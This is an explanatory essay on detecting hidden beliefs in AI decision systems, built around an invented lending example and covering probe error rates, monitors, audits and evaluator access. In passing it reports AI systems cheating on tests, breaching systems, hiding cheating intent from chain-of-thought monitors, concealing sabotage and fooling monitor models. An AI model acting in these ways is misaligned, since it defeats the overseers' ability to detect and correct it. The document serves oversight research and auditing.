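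Haralambiev gives a proof that no efficient probe can predict when a model with a hidden trigger will misbehave, if the trigger is as unpredictable as the functions cryptographers use to imitate randomness. The proof treats the model's activations as no more informative than its input. This seems wrong, because a model has to detect the trigger before it can react to it, so its activations may show whether the trigger is present. There is also no evidence that ordinary training produces such unpredictable triggers, and a trigger such as a question about weight is easy to recognise.

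Whatever one makes of the experiment, a lie detector can miss a hidden belief. Suppose the invented lending system refuses an applicant because it believes his industry will collapse, but represents his short credit history as the real reason. When it gives that reason, it is mistaken about itself rather than lying, so even a perfect lie detector would not flag the answer. A tool that reads the content of the system's beliefs could still find the one about the industry.

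### Rare beliefs and false alarms

Even a detector that responds to the right thing may raise mostly false alarms. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code, which set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens from all the harmless replies instead of one average score per reply. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

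Suppose a lender runs a detector with these error rates on 100,000 decisions, of which 100 involve a hidden belief. It will catch about 73 of the 100. It will also flag 1% of the other 99,900, or 999 harmless decisions. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{0.732 \times 100}{0.732 \times 100 + 0.01 \times 99{,}900} = \frac{73.2}{73.2 + 999} \approx 7\%.$$

An alarm raises the chance of a hidden belief from 0.1% to about 7%, which is useful but far from proof. The correction hardly affects this figure, since an alarm from a detector that caught 96 of the 100 would still raise the chance to only about 9%. It has a larger effect on the number of hidden beliefs the detector misses, which rises from 4 to 27.

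For half of the alarms to be correct, the lender would need to reduce the false-positive rate to about 0.07% and show that it had done so. If a detector raises no false alarms in $n$ harmless cases, the lender can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly $3/n$. To show that the rate is below 0.07%, the lender would therefore need to test the detector on about 4,300 cases it knows are harmless and get no false alarms.

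The 1% in this calculation is also optimistic, because it comes from replies to ordinary instructions, and a detector may respond quite differently to loan refusals. Al Zami and colleagues' role-play detector flagged 1% of ordinary replies but 95% of honest denials.

*Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) found the same problem in language models that check replies for signs of manipulation. The test was easy because the manipulation was overt and confined to a single reply. When GPT-4.1 was told to look for overcautious refusals, it caught 99% of them but also flagged 24% of harmless replies. When half of the replies were manipulative, about four in five of its flags were correct.

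The paper reports five true alarms and 243 false ones in 1,000 replies when prevalence was low, so only 2% of alarms were right. It gives the prevalence as 5%, but five true alarms fit a prevalence of 0.5%. At 5%, about 18% of alarms would be right at the same error rates, so auditors would still be checking mostly harmless replies.

The judges did worse when Srivastav and colleagues did not tell them what kind of manipulation to look for. OpenAI's o3 missed 52% of the manipulative replies and wrongly flagged 3% of the harmless ones, while Claude Opus 4 missed 2% and wrongly flagged 66%. Both models are from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But the same arithmetic applies to any detector, and an overseer usually doesn't know which hidden belief to look for.

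### What would make a detector more believable

How much evidence an overseer needs depends on what they want to claim. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that lie detectors will be useful alongside other auditing tools, from a "strong hope", that they will support claims such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has this goal". They consider the weak hope plausible but think current methods are far from achieving the strong one. Several kinds of evidence could make such claims easier to support.

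**Causal intervention.** Under Herrmann and Levinstein's use requirement, changing the representation that a detector reads should change the model's decisions. In Jayabahu's study, the probe trained on both ally and rival trials read the secret perfectly, but adding its direction to the Gemma model's activations made at most 2 in 1,000 answers to rivals truthful. The test was crude and does not prove that the model ignored the secret, but it shows that use must be tested separately, because even a perfect reading is no evidence of it.

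An intervention can also have the expected effect without changing a belief. Al Zami and colleagues tested Llama on 27 scenarios in which it had a motive to hide an unfavourable fact. Adding a direction based on deceptive characters reduced disclosure from 48% to 20%, while two random directions had no such effect. But the answers also took on the deceptive characters' manner, so the direction may have changed the model's style of speaking rather than its beliefs.

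The change in predictions should therefore be specific to the belief. If an auditor weakens the lending system's representation of "this industry will collapse", predicted defaults should fall for applicants in that industry and stay about the same for everyone else. If they also fall for nurses and teachers, the auditor has probably made the system more lenient in general.

**Agreement between independent methods.** Suppose the lender acts only when two detectors both raise an alarm, and each has the error rates from the earlier calculation. If their errors are independent, both detectors will flag about 54 of the 100 hidden beliefs and only about 10 harmless decisions. The share of alarms that are correct rises from 7% to 84%, but the lender misses 46 hidden beliefs instead of 27.

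Most of this gain disappears if the detectors make the same mistakes. If the second detector repeats half of the first one's false alarms, they will share about 500 false alarms, and only 10% of the joint alarms will be right. Two probes that both respond to the wording of a denial would agree very often, but their agreement would be very weak evidence of a belief. A probe and a test that reruns the decision with altered facts are less likely to share errors, because they use different evidence.

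**Held-out settings.** Researchers should fix the detector and the criteria for success in advance, then test the detector on subjects, prompts and kinds of lie that they did not use to build it. Al Zami and colleagues did this with their main detector, which combined the knowledge direction with a broader set of role-play characters. Its average AUROC was 0.906 on Llama's five datasets in Liars' Bench, but 0.657 on eight datasets from an outside competition, with different models. The lower score would have placed it 16th of 30 entries, well behind a conventional probe they used for comparison.

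Such tests also need good baselines. The role-play detectors' score of 0.72 on identically worded denials would have looked like a modest success without the random directions for comparison. Another useful baseline is a program that uses only the text. On the full set of denials of hazardous knowledge, just checking whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916.

**Predictions about behaviour.** A belief should affect more than the decision in which a detector found it. In the French translation example, a model that represents the user as a woman should write *allée* even though nobody has asked about gender. Smolin and Wilder's method applies the same idea by inferring a degree of belief from some responses and using it to predict others.

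For the lending system, an auditor could write down predictions before running new tests. If the system believes that an industry will collapse, it should also forecast falling employment there, rate the industry's suppliers as riskier and advise an investor to sell shares in that industry. If these predictions fail, the detector may have found only an association between the industry and refused loans. But the belief might also be active only when the system reads a loan application, so the auditor should also predict other lending decisions, such as the loan size the system would offer or the interest rate it would recommend.

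## How could belief detection be used to oversee a working decision system?

An overseer can look for hidden beliefs before a system goes into use, while it is making decisions, and after a decision has caused harm. The time available for each case and the consequences of a false alarm differ at each stage, so an overseer like the lender in the invented example would need more than one method.

### Listing the beliefs that matter

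Probes and direct questions can find only beliefs that someone has thought to look for. The lender should therefore start by asking people who know lending which beliefs could change a decision. This step needs no access to the system. Each entry on the list should be a full proposition, along with what the lender will do if the system believes it:

- *This applicant's industry will collapse within two years.* The system may use this belief, but it has to state it so that someone can check it.
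- *This applicant belongs to an ethnic minority.* If this belief affects decisions, the lender stops using the system until the supplier has fixed it.
- *This application is a test.* The lender gives less weight to the test results and tries the system on live applications.
- *The loan officer will accept any reason that matches the file.* The lender has officers judge more files without seeing the system's recommendation.

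The list of beliefs to test will never be complete, but the lender can add to it with Arcuschin and colleagues' automated search for details that affect decisions. If the lender has access to the model's activations, it can also run a natural language autoencoder on a few hundred old applications and read the resulting descriptions for more beliefs to test. The list can include unlikely beliefs, because ruling one out takes only the time needed to test it.

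### An audit before release

False alarms also do fairly little harm before release, because they cause delay but nobody loses a loan. The lender should set its detectors to flag even weak signs of a hidden belief, then investigate each one with a different kind of test.

Without access to activations, the lender can rerun old applications with the industry changed, or ask the system about each industry directly. Auditors who can read the activations can also add a probe for each belief on the list, and check the probes' results by changing the activations.

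*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, explains why a good lie detector would be especially useful at this stage. A system with harmful goals might deceive its testers and then do damage once in use, for instance by corrupting the training data of later models. If developers caught the deception during testing, they could change the training and try again.

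A clean audit is weaker evidence, because most methods miss a lot and a system can form new beliefs after release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use. Pre-release tests had missed these problems, so the company paused access and used the failures to design new tests.

### A cheap monitor on live decisions

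A monitor that reads every decision has to use little computation, and a probe adds very little once it is trained. If the lender cannot read the system's activations, it can have a second language model read each application along with the system's reasoning and decision.

FAR.AI built several models to show how this second approach can fail. One, a version of Gemma 3 used as a monitor, judged nearly all replies accurately but always passed its own replies when they helped with biological weapons, although nothing in the transcripts labelled them as its own. In another test, a small Llama model used as a monitor approved a program that just returned the answer its one test case expected. The monitor's prompt had warned about this trick, but the program came with a long, confident explanation, which the monitor repeated almost word for word in its verdict. FAR.AI constructed these failures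 deliberately, so they don't show how often such failures occur.

When hidden beliefs are rare, most of a probe's alarms may be false, so an alarm should trigger a check and never decide a case by itself. The lender can hold a flagged refusal for a day while an officer judges the file without seeing the system's recommendation. A clinic may not be able to wait, so if the monitor flags a system's advice not to test a patient, and the test is cheap and safe, the doctor should order it.

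Several alarms together can be more informative than one. If 40 of a month's alarms concern one industry, the lender should investigate that industry, even though any single alarm is probably false. But a cluster of alarms does not prove that the system has a belief about the industry, because the probe may be reacting to words that are common in applications from that industry.

The lender also needs to know what the monitor misses, and random checks are a poor way to find out. In the earlier calculation, the detector missed 27 hidden beliefs among roughly 98,900 unflagged decisions. A random sample of 1,000 of those decisions would contain at least one of the 27 with probability

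$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{27}{98{,}900}\right)^{1000} \approx 24\%.$$

A better check is to build models with known hidden beliefs ("model organisms"), run applications through them and count how many cases the monitor catches. Each model needs its own trained probe, and the results may not carry over to beliefs that arise naturally.

### A closer look at flagged cases

Once a monitor has narrowed down the cases, the lender can run tests on them that take more computation. Suppose it flags 1,070 of 100,000 decisions. The lender reruns each flagged application, changing five details one at a time and running each change ten times because the output varies by chance. That takes 53,500 extra runs, about half as many as the system needed to make the original decisions. Doing the same for every application would take 5 million.

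If changing the industry turns most refusals into acceptances, the lender has good evidence that industry affected the decisions, whether or not the original alarm was right. If nothing changes, the officer should decide the case on its merits and record the alarm as unconfirmed, since the belief may depend on a detail that the test didn't change.

If the lender has access to the model's activations, it can also use an autoencoder to find details that may be worth altering. The autoencoder's descriptions rarely state causes, so the lender still has to test each detail by altering it and rerunning the model.

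### An inquiry after harm

An investigator wants to know what the system represented when it made a harmful decision. Storing all of its activations in case of an inquiry would take a lot of space. At two bytes per number, a single layer with 4,096 activations per token takes about 16 megabytes for a 2,000-token application, or 1.6 terabytes for 100,000 applications. Keeping the full text and recomputing the activations later is usually more practical, but it requires the same model weights. A lender that rents its model therefore needs a contract obliging the supplier to keep old versions for as long as applicants can complain.

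In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a security test. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI staff struggled that summer to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. OpenAI's leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, a start-up that makes tools for studying models' internal workings.

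Outside researchers also investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three of them had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose reports often missed key details or were wrong. A belief detector could help investigators decide what to read first, but they would still have to verify what it found.

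A false positive at this stage could lead the lender to fix the wrong thing and leave the real cause in place, so investigators should treat a detected belief as one possible explanation and test others. The applicants shouldn't have to wait for the answer. If the refusals were wrong, the lender can reverse them before anyone knows which belief caused them.

The main methods suit different points in this sequence:

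| Method | Access needed | Cost | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun a decision with one detail changed | Inputs and outputs | Several runs per case | Audit, closer look, inquiry |
| Compare stated probabilities with decisions | Inputs, outputs and known outcomes | Low, but outcomes take time | Audit on old cases |
| Ask about the suspected belief in a new conversation | Inputs and outputs | Low | Audit, closer look |
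| Have another model read the reasoning | Inputs, outputs and full reasoning text | Moderate | Live monitor |
| Probe | Activations and labelled examples | Low per case after training | Live monitor, audit |
| Activation oracle or natural language autoencoder | Activations | High | Finding unsuspected beliefs in an audit, closer look or inquiry |
| Change the activations | Activations and the ability to edit them | High, needs experts | Testing whether a belief caused a decision |

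### What developers and deployers do now

Developers publish safety reports called system cards with new models, and Anthropic's include some white-box results. The 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Analyses of its internal states indicated that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive, which would be hard to establish from the actions alone.

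Developers may still release a model after such findings. According to the technology site AllThings.How, when Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.7's internal representations of being tested, deceptive behaviour increased more than it had in earlier models. The company wrote that this needed further work, and released the model without fully resolving it. In the abstract of its card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic also reported that the model had become better at concealing sabotage, but not enough to affect the decision to deploy it.

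It is less clear how much white-box methods influence release decisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and work. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he explains that his team has moved from trying to understand models completely to methods it can test on current ones. These remarks don't show which results would delay a release.

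No hospital, lender or government agency appears to have reported using white-box methods to find out what its decision system believes. Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* (2026) describes Goodfire as "landing real enterprise deployments", but businesses can use white-box tools for other purposes, such as blocking unwanted output. These deployments are therefore not evidence that anyone is checking for hidden beliefs behind decisions about people.

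### Who can read the activations?

The lender could ask its supplier to run a probe on each application and return the score. But the supplier would then be checking its own product, and might not want to report a problem. The lender could instead run an open model on its own computers and read the activations itself. That would require more expertise, and the open model might be worse at the job. An independent auditor could also examine the supplier's model.

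In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the evaluators would have "employee-like access". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, in negotiations over the details, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

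On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. The team's six members have company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. If those tools include the ones Anthropic uses to read activations, METR could check claims about what a model believes. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

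METR can publish without Anthropic's permission. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, for example, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

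Anthropic had earlier named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. The two companies already run a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this arrangement with an open letter from a group of evaluators, who argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

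On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine OpenAI's controls, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal such attempts. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, and METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

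Of the four projects, Goodfire's is the closest to belief detection, because its researchers will analyse models' internal states during training. Their main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, as the blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. Thezvi thinks the four projects are worthwhile but fall well short of the access Altman promised.

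*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale objected that only two of the evaluating organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list.

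Even if evaluators had full access to these companies, our lender would not learn what its own system believes about applicants, because the evaluators are studying the developers' models and safety practices. A belief that an industry is collapsing might appear only when a model reads the lender's instructions and files, so someone would have to test the model with them.

### What state audit laws require

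Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) describes Illinois Senate Bill 315, signed on 6 July 2026, as the first US state law to require annual independent audits of the largest AI developers. From 2028, an outside auditor must check whether each developer complies with the law. The requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations.

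The law also requires developers to report certain incidents within 72 hours. These include cases where a model, outside a controlled test, deceives its developer to evade oversight in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophic harm. A belief detector could provide evidence of such deception, since a false statement alone doesn't show whether a model was lying or mistaken. But a developer that reported every alarm would send the authorities many false ones, so it would need to check alarms quickly.

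The 60 refused loans would fall outside the Illinois law. Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a catastrophic risk under the law involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) says the law's duties fall on a few very large developers, not ordinary business users. Colorado's 2024 law instead places duties on those who develop or use AI for important decisions about jobs, credit and housing.

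It is also unclear what an Illinois audit will involve. TechNet, an industry group, objected that the law would make private auditors reach highly subjective judgements without national standards, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. This would be a particular problem for belief detection, because researchers still disagree about what counts as a successful test.

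### Why training against a detector can spoil it

If a developer finds a hidden belief with a probe and then trains the model to lower the probe's score, the model could stop using the belief or start stating it, as the developer wants. But training could also change how the model encodes the belief so that the probe no longer responds. Both outcomes earn the same reward, so training may produce whichever requires the smaller change to the weights. When Baker and colleagues penalized a model for revealing an intention to cheat in its chain of thought, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing the intention.

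A developer can weaken a detector even without training on its score, by discarding the models it flags. Suppose 20 of 100 versions of a model have a hidden motive, and a detector finds 15 of them with no false alarms. Discarding those 15 lowers the share with the motive from 20% to about 6% (5 of 85). But the detector has already missed the remaining five, so a second clean result from it would provide no further reassurance.

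A developer should reserve at least one detector for the final audit and not use it in training or in choosing between versions. Fixing the cause of a hidden belief, such as the faulty training data behind Claude's Russian replies, is also safer than training the model until the detector stops flagging it.

Training a model against a detector may not always make the detector unreliable. FAR.AI reports early signs that white-box detectors can withstand such training, and hopes that sufficiently robust ones could eventually help train honest models. But it does not think the research has reached that point.

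### Are the methods reliable enough?

Nanda (2025) argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that current research, including interpretability (the study of what happens inside models), will not produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems. This is a serious objection to any plan that depends on a detector to approve a system for dangerous work.

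But Nanda still recommends interpretability as one of several layers of defence, and he thinks black-box methods have serious flaws too. A second layer helps even if it misses many cases. If a probe misses 27% of hidden beliefs and a test with altered details misses 40%, and their misses are independent, the two together would miss about 11%. The lender would have to investigate more false alarms, and the benefit would be smaller if both methods missed the same cases.

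The methods may also improve. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire claimed that researchers can now understand most neurons, a network's individual units, even in very large models. He estimated that roughly 90% of the "neuron poles" in one Qwen model have one main function. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi considers this a solid contribution that some people have overstated. Cammarata's claim is also about single concepts rather than whole beliefs.

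### Simpler models and decisions kept by people

Some researchers would avoid the problem by not using opaque models. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough for people to read. She reasoned that an explanation added to an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because one that was always right could replace the model. She also disputed that simple models are generally less accurate. In one of her examples, three short rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool used in US courts.

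Rudin's argument is persuasive for our lender. Income, debts and repayment history fit easily into a simple points system, and a refused applicant could see exactly why. Such a system could not contain a hidden belief that an industry was about to collapse. It also could not alert the lender to a real collapse, but an economist could do that openly and let managers decide what to change.

Simple rules are less useful when the evidence is medical images or long documents. But the lender could have a language model extract facts from documents, such as an applicant's income and employer, and use a readable formula to make the decision. A hidden belief might still distort the extracted facts, but an officer could check each one against the original document. For many loan decisions, this would probably be better than an opaque system with a belief detector.

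Other decisions may be unsuitable for AI however well people monitor it. If a system mistakes a radar signal for an incoming missile, a detector might reveal that belief without showing that it is false, and officers might have only minutes to act. Keeping a person formally in charge won't help much if she lacks the time or evidence to challenge the system. She needs an independent source of information, and a safe option if that source conflicts with the system.

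Better detectors could also encourage people to delegate more decisions to AI systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that the opacity of these systems keeps them out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical uses, where a few mistakes could be very harmful. If detectors made the systems seem safe before they were, more people would be exposed to the hidden beliefs that detectors still miss. FAR.AI also considers it risky to deploy an untrusted model and rely on lie detection alone. A detector's failure matters more when the decision can't be reversed, as with a missile launch, than when it can, as with a refused loan.
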